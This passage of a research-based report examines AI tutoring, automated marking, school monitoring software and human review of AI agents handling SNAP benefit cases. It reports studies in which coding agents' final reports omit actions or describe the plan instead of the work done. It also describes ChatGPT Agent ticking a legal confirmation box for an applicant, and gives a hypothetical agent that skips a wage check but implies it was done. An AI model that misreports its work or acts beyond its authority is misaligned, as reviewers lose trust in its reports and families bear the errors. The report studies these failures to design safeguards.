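A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.33 standard deviations would move an average pupil past about 13 in every 100 classmates. Conversions into months of schooling are much less reliable. The Python researchers say their gain of 0.15 could be worth six to nine months by some estimates, while on a scale widely used in England it would be worth about two.

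None of these trials tested an agent with the power to change grades or contact parents. They also lasted only weeks or months. The Medly trial lost 31% of its pupils before the final test, more of them from the comparison group than from the Medly group, so its result could be too high or too low, depending on who left. In November 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* reported a positive result from a much wider range of institutions, again with a tool shaped by teachers. However, Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in schools were high-quality studies of cause and effect.

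The LearnLM trial had by far the closest supervision. Seventeen expert tutors read all 3,617 messages the model drafted and sent 74.4% of them unchanged. They most often stepped in to slow down or end a line of questioning before the pupil got fed up, or to make the tone warmer. One tutor described a child who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking why.

The developers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of the messages, and nothing harmful. But those five came from a review of the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten. The count excludes any wrong explanation that a tutor approved without noticing, so the true error rate could be higher. The advantage over human tutors is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial is decent evidence that a tutor with LearnLM is about as good as a tutor without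 it, but it doesn't show how well LearnLM would do alone.

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in which a language model gave human tutors live suggestions. Those tutors' pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a skill, and the weakest and least experienced tutors gained most. This may be the more useful result for schools in poor areas, if they have more trouble hiring experienced tutors.

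### Poorer and disabled pupils

Only some of the trials report results for disadvantaged pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial of Maths-Whizz, reports that pupils eligible for free school meals made two extra months' progress with it, compared with one month for pupils overall. The children used it for an average of only 32 minutes a week.

In the Medly trial, disadvantaged pupils gained 0.28 standard deviations and the others 0.35. The trial had too few disadvantaged pupils to tell whether they really gained less, and the plausible range for their gain runs from no benefit to a large one. The two trials neither support nor rule out the fear that AI tutoring mainly helps better-off children. In both trials, adults chose the tool and pupils had a set time to use it, and differences between families probably matter least under those conditions.

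The evidence is much thinner for disabled pupils. *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities*, a meta-analysis, included 16 studies. Five were on learning disabilities, four on autism, three on intellectual disability, and only one each on several other conditions, including physical disability. Most of the participants came from a few large studies of learning disabilities.

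Another review, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities*, calls the evidence "unanimously positive" but methodologically limited. When every small study reports success, some failures probably went unpublished. The tools ranged from virtual reality to games to ChatGPT, and one study had only 15 pupils. These studies don't show how an agent would treat a pupil who writes slowly, communicates through a device or needs extra time. An agent that interpreted long pauses as lost interest, for example, could badly misjudge such a pupil.

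### Wrong marks

Bad tutoring can hold back a pupil's learning, but a wrong mark can also keep her out of a course. In 2025, scoring software gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, NBC10 Boston reported. A third-grade teacher in Lowell read her pupils' essays over the summer and thought some of the scores made no sense. A district official then read about 1,000 essays and found one scored zero that deserved six out of seven. The state blamed a temporary technical problem, had the essays rescored, and notified 145 districts.

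The software, an automated decision system, had learned to score from essays that people had already marked. The state corrected the 1,400 wrong scores before they became final, and they made up only about 0.2% of the roughly 750,000 essays in the tests. But people were already rereading 10% of the essays the software scored. If they chose those essays at random, they should have read about 140 of the wrongly scored ones, yet the alarm was raised by a teacher who knew the children. Unlike the students who received England's 2020 exam grades, these eight- and nine-year-olds had no predicted scores to compare with their results.

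Texas began using software to score most written answers in its state tests in late 2023. The Dallas school district later asked for about 4,600 tests to be marked again, and around 2,000 received higher scores. Because the district chose tests that looked wrong, this share is not the software's overall error rate. Finding such errors can depend on a district having the staff to check, so pupils in a small district with the same errors may have kept their lower scores.

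Newer language models can mark many kinds of work without special training. Vanacore and colleagues report promising results on short answers, reflective essays and maths, usually after researchers gave the models detailed marking criteria and examples. Even then, the models made some mistakes in maths, and their marks didn't always match those of human markers.

Average agreement can also hide unequal errors. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS (2024) had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 essays by US pupils in grades 8 to 12 on a six-point scale. It gave white, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points less than human markers had, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 points less. If a school added 0.9 to every mark, the average would look fine, but Asian American pupils would still score about 0.2 points below their human marks. The study doesn't explain the difference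 or show that the human marks were fair. GPT-4o is well out of date, and the researchers gave it no marked examples. A school could easily run the same check on any current model before letting it grade.

In the Medly trial, AI marked the tests, and the class teacher checked every mark and could change it before entering it. This is probably reasonable for five short science answers. It would save much less time on long essays, because a teacher has to read the essay to check its mark properly.

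### False alarms about self-harm and violence

Many American schools also use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, uses AI to flag possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, and its staff review the flagged text before alerting the school.

In 2025, the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which had received more than 1,200 alerts from Gaggle's monitoring software in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

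When a problem is rare, most alarms can be false, as with software that checks SNAP cases. If 20 of a district's 10,000 pupils are at serious risk in a given month, software that flags 90% of them and 1% of the rest would raise 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones.

A high share of false alarms may still be worth accepting if an alert leads a counsellor to ask a pupil quietly how she is doing. A false alarm then causes a few awkward minutes, which is far less serious than missing a pupil whose life is at risk. But schools don't always respond so gently. In Tennessee in 2023, Gaggle's software flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke about killing people, which she had made in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her. Police arrested her the same morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the product as intended, and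 that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

The Lawrence figures also don't measure how many pupils in danger the software missed, because they cover only the alerts it raised. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from this kind of monitoring. Suppliers can point to pupils an alert may have saved, but finding out whether monitoring prevents suicides would require comparing similar schools with and without it.

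### Do the risks outweigh the benefits?

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution's *A new direction for students in an AI world* concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". Its researchers spent a year consulting more than 500 students, teachers, parents and technologists in 50 countries. They also reviewed over 400 studies and convened a Delphi panel, in which experts give their views over several rounds. They called the project a "premortem", an attempt to work out what could go wrong before it does.

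The Brookings Institution's *AI's future for students is in our hands* warns mainly that AI's harms could undermine the abilities children need to benefit from it. Children who let AI think for them may never learn enough to notice when it is wrong. The report adds that chatbots can foster emotional dependence, and that disadvantaged students may be more likely to use AI in place of their own thinking. It also accepts that AI can make lessons more accessible to disabled and multilingual pupils. Rebecca Winthrop, one of the report's researchers, told NPR in an interview carried by GBH that richer schools will be able to buy more accurate models.

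The conclusion is the Brookings researchers' judgement, not a calculation from measured harms and benefits. In *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), a review for the National Education Policy Center, education professor William Penuel objected that the work doesn't systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. A teacher's worry in a focus group and a randomised trial are both useful, but they can't settle the same questions. The researchers also considered unsupervised use at home and AI companions, which are very different from half an hour of science revision set by a teacher.

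The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) found that general-purpose chatbots often improve students' work without improving their learning, and that the advantage can disappear or reverse in exams without AI. Tools designed or used for teaching tend to produce lasting gains. This distinction fits the trial results better than a single conclusion about all AI in schools.

Supporters of supervised tutoring make much the same point. Third Space Learning's *One-To-One Tutoring Works* argues that most criticism applies to pupils using ChatGPT for homework, not to structured programmes that teachers oversee. It adds that demanding perfection from AI tutors while accepting the present system keeps disadvantaged pupils behind, because most tutoring has so far gone to families who could pay. The company has an interest because it sells tutoring, but the argument is fair. As with benefits agents,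 though, someone has to show that the imperfect tool does more good than harm.

The trials partly show that for test scores. They can't resolve the Brookings researchers' deeper worry, because a child's ability to think independently could decline over years without showing up in a four-week trial. The evidence so far supports using purpose-built tutors for limited periods with a teacher involved, but not giving children an unrestricted chatbot. There is almost no evidence on agents that run whole courses.

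The UK government plans to make AI tutoring tools available to English schools by the end of 2027, and says they could support up to 450,000 children a year on free school meals in years 9 to 11 alone. Schools Week reports that it has promised to "robustly test" them first. Having an expert read every message, as in the LearnLM trial, would be very expensive at that scale, so the government will need evidence from pupils who use the tools with the supervision schools can afford. Eedi's *Launched* announced a second trial that should help, with results due in summer 2026. It compares human tutors working alone with tutors who review every AI message, and measures their pupils' progress on a standardised test.

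## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Many organisations that use AI on benefits cases, prescriptions or school marks promise that a person checks the output. Michigan says its staff remain responsible for every SNAP decision, and in the Medly trial a teacher confirmed every mark. Other industries also depend on people, and Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

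Human review fails when a reviewer misses an agent's mistake or rejects its correct answer. Either failure can cut a family's benefits, for example when a caseworker distrusts a correct income figure and replaces it with a wrong one.

### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

The best evidence from social services comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. Between May and July 2025, they gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, help people apply for many programmes but don't decide cases.

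The researchers based the questions on mistakes that state agencies often make, so the test was hard. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only older or disabled clients can.

Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, answered the questions alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had written the suggestions in advance, and SNAP experts had checked them. The researchers then mixed right and wrong suggestions so that each caseworker's "chatbot" was between 53% and 100% accurate. Because the researchers set the accuracy, the results depend less on how good those two models were.

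| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst group of suggestions added 8 points, and the best added 27. Guessing at random would have scored 20–25%.

Wrong suggestions still made caseworkers much less accurate. Unaided caseworkers correctly answered 38% of the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered that by about 18 percentage points, while a right one raised it by about 35. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Most of the caseworkers it misled would probably have answered correctly without it.

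A chatbot therefore has to be more accurate to help on some questions than on others. Across all 35 questions, the gain from right suggestions outweighs the loss from wrong ones once the chatbot is right about a third of the time (18 ÷ 53). If 75% of caseworkers answer an easy question correctly on their own and 25% do so after a wrong suggestion, the chatbot would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to help, even if every caseworker answered correctly after a right suggestion. The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

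### Why better advice stopped helping

Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy but began to level off once the chatbot was about 80% accurate. Anyone who accepted every suggestion from a perfect chatbot would have scored 100%, but on hard questions, wholly correct suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 22% to only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau". They expect underreliance to be a much larger problem than misplaced trust as chatbots improve.

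The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, but their results suggest that trust is only part of the problem. Caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was, with a correlation between perceived and actual accuracy of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed didn't change noticeably with the chatbot's quality. Someone who follows most suggestions regardless of quality will accept many of a bad chatbot's errors and reject many of a good one's correct answers. Persuading caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would lead them to reject fewer correct answers but accept more errors.

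About 37% of the caseworkers failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers also get distracted on the job. Leaving them out gave similar results. Suggestions didn't save meaningful time, with a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

The test also differs from reviewing an agent's work. Each question presented one rule and listed the right answer among four or five options. A completed SNAP renewal may have dozens of entries, with nothing to indicate which one to doubt. To catch the misread pay stub, a reviewer would have to think to check whether it covered one week or two. Caseworkers taking the test had to choose an answer, whereas a reviewer can approve an agent's work without thinking about it. But a reviewer in a benefits office can open the pay stub, while the researchers asked their caseworkers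 not to look anything up. The experiment therefore doesn't measure what share of an agent's errors a reviewer would catch.

### Doctors and teachers

Training in AI doesn't reliably protect people from its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received the original advice. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

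Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

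Doctors can also give good advice from AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, but seeing its results didn't improve their average accuracy because they relied on it too little.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI assistant's answers and sources. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors adopted the assistant's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted its answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

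Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers exact quotations from the rules so that they can check a chatbot's advice. The dermatology study shows how this could backfire. Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported a wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign convincing sources, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Still, a genuine rule that doesn't apply to a family could easily mislead their caseworker.

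Teachers have trouble correcting a wrong mark even when the right one is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of work marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist stating which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 in some cases, with four correct answers, and 2 in others, with only one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

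When teachers saw a mark that was three points too harsh and thought a colleague had given it, their own marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair one on average. This gap was 22% larger when they thought an AI had given the mark. When the mark was too generous, teachers' own marks were even further from the fair one (about 1.8 or 1.9 points), but the AI label made no detectable difference. Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers seemed to defer most to harsh AI marks, and a school might naturally choose these teachers to supervise its AI.

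Someone who often overrules AI isn't necessarily a better reviewer. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical lecturers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each required. When the lecturers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time.

### Time pressure and who judges first

Time pressure may make reviewers' mistakes more severe without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure left the 7% rate roughly unchanged but made the resulting errors more severe. This finding comes from a simple comparison of averages on a small number of cases. It is also weak evidence about heavy caseloads,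 because working against the clock for an hour is different from having too many files for months.

The order in which the person and the AI judge a case seems to matter more. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom problems, half with good AI advice and half with misleading advice. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own answer first got 53.5% right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When it was good, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%), though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from judging first.

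*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial of 70 US doctors, found no advantage in having doctors reach their own diagnosis before consulting the AI. Doctors who consulted a version of GPT-4 from the start scored 85%, and those who made their own diagnosis first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI from the start did 8.9 points better.

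The results are compatible because Yan deliberately made half the advice wrong, whereas Everett and colleagues used an AI that did at least as well alone as the doctors did with it. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice helps people resist bad advice, but it can also make them stick to their own answer when the AI's is better. It is therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong or a missed error would do serious harm.

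Everett and colleagues also noticed that their AI tended to repeat the doctor's answer if it saw that answer first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An AI opinion influenced in this way is much less useful as a check on the doctor's.

### Reviewing work that is already finished

People reviewing an agent have to check a long chain of actions instead of one suggestion. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. The employees could edit the agent's plan or take over, but 10 of the 12 attempts still ended with a wrong answer.

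In another task, the agent had added three items to a food order, according to its log. A participant believed the log, but only two items were in the basket. The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

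A sensible process is weak evidence that the result is right, especially if the agent wrote the account of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs from 5,851 real sessions. A typical report mentioned about one action in eleven. A report doesn't need to list every file the agent opened, but the reports were no fuller in sessions that people later had to correct. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it did.

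These were programming tasks, but the same pattern would be dangerous in a benefits office. An agent might plan to check a family's wages against state records, skip the check, and then write a summary that implies it was done. A reviewer would need the log or the wage records to find out. Utah's doctors faced a related problem, because they judged renewals on information the agent had gathered.

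Missing information is particularly hard to spot. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes, explains that to notice an omission, a reader has to realise that something should be there. In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have been too strict.

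Checking everything against the original documents would solve much of this, but it could take as long as doing the work by hand. People also tend to defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Reviewers may therefore approve long, complicated cases too readily, although those cases most need careful review.

### One error in a hundred cases

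Reviewers also have to stay alert when almost everything they see is right. If a caseworker reviews 40 cases a day from an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of them, she will come across a mistake every two and a half days on average. There is about a 5% chance that her next 300 cases, more than seven days' work, will contain no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

If an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of them, she will find about one a week, and the other 50 will reach families. She has no way of knowing about those 50, so the agent appears to her to be wrong only once in 200 cases, which gives her a reason to check less carefully.

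Reviewers may catch fewer than half of the errors when errors are this rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the "prevalence effect", in which people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) similarly warns that when medical AI is highly accurate, its remaining errors can be more likely to go unnoticed. Errors were much more common in the caseworker experiment, where some people saw a wrong suggestion on almost every other question.

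When an agent becomes more accurate, the final results may therefore improve less than the agent does. If an agent is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 1% of all cases end up wrong. If the error rate falls to 2% but reviewers relax and catch only half, 1% of cases still end up wrong.

Rejecting right answers can do even more harm. The review rule does not count correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. If the caseworker wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct cases, she creates 99 new errors while fixing 50. The total rises from 100 to 149, so if all errors are equally harmful, families would have been better off without her review. Her review reduces the number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than about one in 200 correct cases.

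### When review works

Human review can still help. In the dermatology study, seeing the AI's answer led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon only 23 right ones. Review can also remove many errors when they are common and the reviewer knows the case. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians editing a note can often remember what the patient said, but caseworkers reading an agent's file usually can't.

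Warnings about particular cases can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw both aids together, the trial can't show which one worked. A green light on a wrong answer could also give false reassurance, much as a convincing citation did in the dermatology study.

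Another approach is to send people only the cases the AI is unsure about. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when grading short answers. In a test on 180 answers, it sent 16.1% to a teacher, and these included 75% of the large grading errors. A random check of the same size would have included only about 16% of them. But teachers may not correct every error they see. If they corrected 80% of the large errors sent to them, they would fix 60% of all the large errors.

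Two almost equally accurate systems can require different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same level of reliability.

The share of SNAP errors that reviewers would correct is still mostly a guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates AI-assisted case review, assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. A state could measure the true share by planting known errors in the files its staff review, as the trials with doctors did, and removing any that staff miss before those errors affect a family.

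## Which safeguards suit which actions?

The actions in a single benefit renewal don't all need the same protection. Reading a pay stub changes nothing for the family, but closing the case can leave them short of food for weeks. The review rule favours using people where a mistake would do serious harm that can't be fully repaired, and leaving most other work to the agent.

An agency partly controls how easily an action can be reversed, and delaying the action can protect people as well as a check can. If a case closure takes effect as soon as the AI agent saves it, a mistake costs the family money at once. If it takes effect two weeks later, after a letter and a phone call, the family may only have to correct the mistake over the phone.

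The table applies this to the warehouse worker's renewal. Her own agent could help with the first six steps, and the state's agent with the last. The state's agent would also read documents, flag mismatches and ask questions.

| Step | What the agent may do alone | What it must leave to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Open the papers for this renewal and any wage records it may use | Papers it can't read |
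| Filling in fields | Enter facts that have a source, in a draft | Facts that have no source |
| Flagging a mismatch | Compare the papers and point out differences | Deciding which figure is right |
| Asking the client | Send a clear question and a reminder | Deciding what to do if she doesn't reply |
| Signing | Show her the full legal text | Reading and signing it |
| Submitting | Send the version she signed and get a receipt | Giving the go-ahead |
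| Deciding and closing the case | Renew the benefit if she meets the rules | Any refusal, cut or termination |

### Reading and drafting

An agent can't misuse a function it doesn't have. Engineers call the principle of giving it only the access its task requires least privilege. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the basic components of an agent, along with channels for human approval, ways to undo actions, and logs. For this renewal, the state's agent needs to open one household's papers, look up its wages and write to a draft. Without access to other households' files, it can't close the case of another woman with the same name. If it has no way to withdraw an appeal, it can't do so even if the model would disobey an instruction not to.

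Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from misusing information it needs to read. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks involving private data, with nobody trying to trick them. None completed every task both correctly and safely. An agent that has to read the worker's new address could still copy it into a letter to a former partner who used to be on the same case. It would be safer to keep addresses out of the agent's text and have ordinary software add each one from the recipient's own record.

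Georgia already separates drafting from deciding, using an older kind of software that follows fixed rules. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a bot fills in some SNAP renewals from documents applicants sent electronically and flags anything that doesn't match the state's records. A caseworker then reviews the case and decides whether to renew it.

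An AI agent can guess, so it needs an extra restriction. The draft could reject any entry without a source, such as a page and line number. That should have blocked the false statements about a Social Security number in the trial in Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP? (Part 1)*. It wouldn't block the income figure misread from a pay stub, because that entry has a source. Showing caseworkers a picture of the stub beside the figure would help them catch that mistake if they compare the two.

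### When a fact is missing or two papers disagree

Agents are still bad at recognising when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair differed from the other only by a change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. To pass, an agent had to complete the unchanged task and refuse or ask for clarification on the changed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%.

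The average was only 28% when the agent found conflicting evidence during its work, as happens in a renewal when a pay stub and a wage record disagree. Where a problem came up partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it, so failing to notice the problem was often not the cause. The models also weren't noticeably more careful when the task would change a record than when it only asked for a report.

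Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how many tasks agents complete when they have to notice missing information and ask for it. They removed a few essential facts from coding and database tasks, but let the agent ask a simulated colleague for them. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to realise what was missing and ask, it solved 39.3%, and the other three models did worse. Most gaps became apparent only once the work had begun. Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the request. An agent handling a renewal therefore has to be able to pause and ask questions partway through, as well as at the start.

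Both tests used models that have since been replaced, and neither involved benefits. But newer models seem to have the same problem. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) tested four frontier models that had to plan things like nurses' shifts from incomplete requests. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similar facts that made no difference. A benefits agent that did the same would send families to find documents that couldn't affect the result, and miss about half of those that could.

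A common proposal is for the agent to escalate whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. On the earlier invented figures, a denial is worth reviewing unless the chance of error is below about 1.9%, so the threshold would be roughly 98%. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a small model that hands work to a stronger one when it expects to fail, and finds in simulations that the method fails when the small model's confidence is badly calibrated. The misread stub might get past any threshold, because its numbers were perfectly legible.

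Fixed triggers catch this kind of mistake more dependably. Ordinary software can pass a case to a caseworker whenever a required fact has no source, two sources differ by more than a set amount, or income has changed by more than, say, 30% since the last renewal. The warehouse worker's income would appear to have doubled, tripping the last trigger even if the agent didn't flag a problem. But if the triggers are too sensitive, caseworkers will get so many alerts that they start dismissing them.

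Clients may drop out each time they are asked for information, so the agent should check existing records first, then put any remaining questions in one message. If a client doesn't reply, a caseworker should try to reach them another way. Michigan's MiDAS software treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud, but an agent shouldn't treat it as an answer of any kind.

### Who signs and submits?

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits? (Part 2)* divides the people who have traditionally helped others with government forms into three roles. Assisters, such as SNAP outreach workers, explain a programme, gather documents and prepare forms, but aren't legally liable for those forms. Preparers, such as paid tax preparers, are liable for what they submit. Representatives act in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk of doing so. Propel argues that AI agents should be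 assisters, because software can't be held liable under current US law.

That reasoning is incomplete. An agent can't be liable, but the company that sells it can, just as a tax firm can answer for the forms it prepares. If every agent is only an assister, the applicant carries the legal risk of an income figure that she didn't enter and may not understand. Propel would also benefit from a role without liability. The assister role keeps the decision to sign with the applicant, which is a good reason to adopt it, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the software makes a mistake.

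Propel proposes four design principles:

1. Agents should identify applications as AI-assisted, and governments should track what happens to them.
2. Agents shouldn't sign anything or tick a legal box unless the user has seen the complete text.
3. Users should always be able to get into their own accounts and to revoke the agent's access.
4. Users should have the chance to review any information that could affect their eligibility or the size of their benefit.

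The first principle would let a state check whether AI-assisted applicants were being refused more often. It would also let a state treat them with more suspicion, so the state should probably hide the label from the caseworker who decides the case. Disclosure isn't yet normal practice. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that most agents don't tell users or third parties by default that they are AI.

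The principles are partly a response to a 2015 failure involving ordinary software. Intuit had added a feature called Benefit Assist to TurboTax, its tax program, which used people's tax details to check whether they might qualify for SNAP and let them apply. According to Propel, Intuit listed itself as the applicants' authorized representative and faxed the forms to state offices without coordinating with the states. Some offices received pages containing only symbols.

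The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015) explains why states couldn't ignore the applications. Any form with a name, an address and a signature was valid, even if the applicant had signed with a mouse, and the usual deadlines applied. The department had no power to make Intuit stop. Intuit stopped sending applications on 30 January, but the North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services' letter to county offices, *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), reports that by 6 February TurboTax was directing users to the state's own website without the state's knowledge. The benefit amounts TurboTax showed people appeared to be wrong, and some families who already received SNAP were applying again because they expected the higher amount.

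A test with one state would probably have exposed both problems. A family whose faxed form arrived as symbols might have believed that it had applied, so an agent should treat a form as submitted only after the agency confirms that it has a readable copy.

Developers have trained some agents to ask before they act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of relevant actions, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before essentially all payments and high-stakes messages. But nine months later, in Propel's trial, ChatGPT Agent ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal terms. The training may have covered payments better than tick boxes. A website can avoid relying on this training by requiring the applicant's signature in a separate step that the agent can't complete, then locking the form so that nothing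 changes before submission.

Her signature protects her only if she can spot a mistake, and few people will reread a long form. The signing page could start with the few facts that determine the benefit. If her two-week stub shows $1,100, she earns about $2,380 a month, but the agent's misreading makes it about $4,770. She would probably notice "You earn $4,770 a month" at once, and she can check that figure better than a caseworker can because she knows what she earns.

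### Approving without the power to deny

Language models can misapply rules that have exceptions to exceptions. Suppose a late form ends a claim unless the applicant was in hospital, but still ends it if someone else had authority to file for her. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested such rules in 225 scenarios. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on spacecraft and wrongly refused the other seven. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, the model got all 70 attempts wrong. Instructions written to fix the problem cut the wrongful refusals to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

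By April, most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. An agency could just as easily get an unannounced change for the worse. Coded rules, by contrast, don't change until someone edits them. In the researchers' design, a language model helps to write the rules as code, and ordinary software then applies them to each case. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme propose a similar combination for tax in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*.

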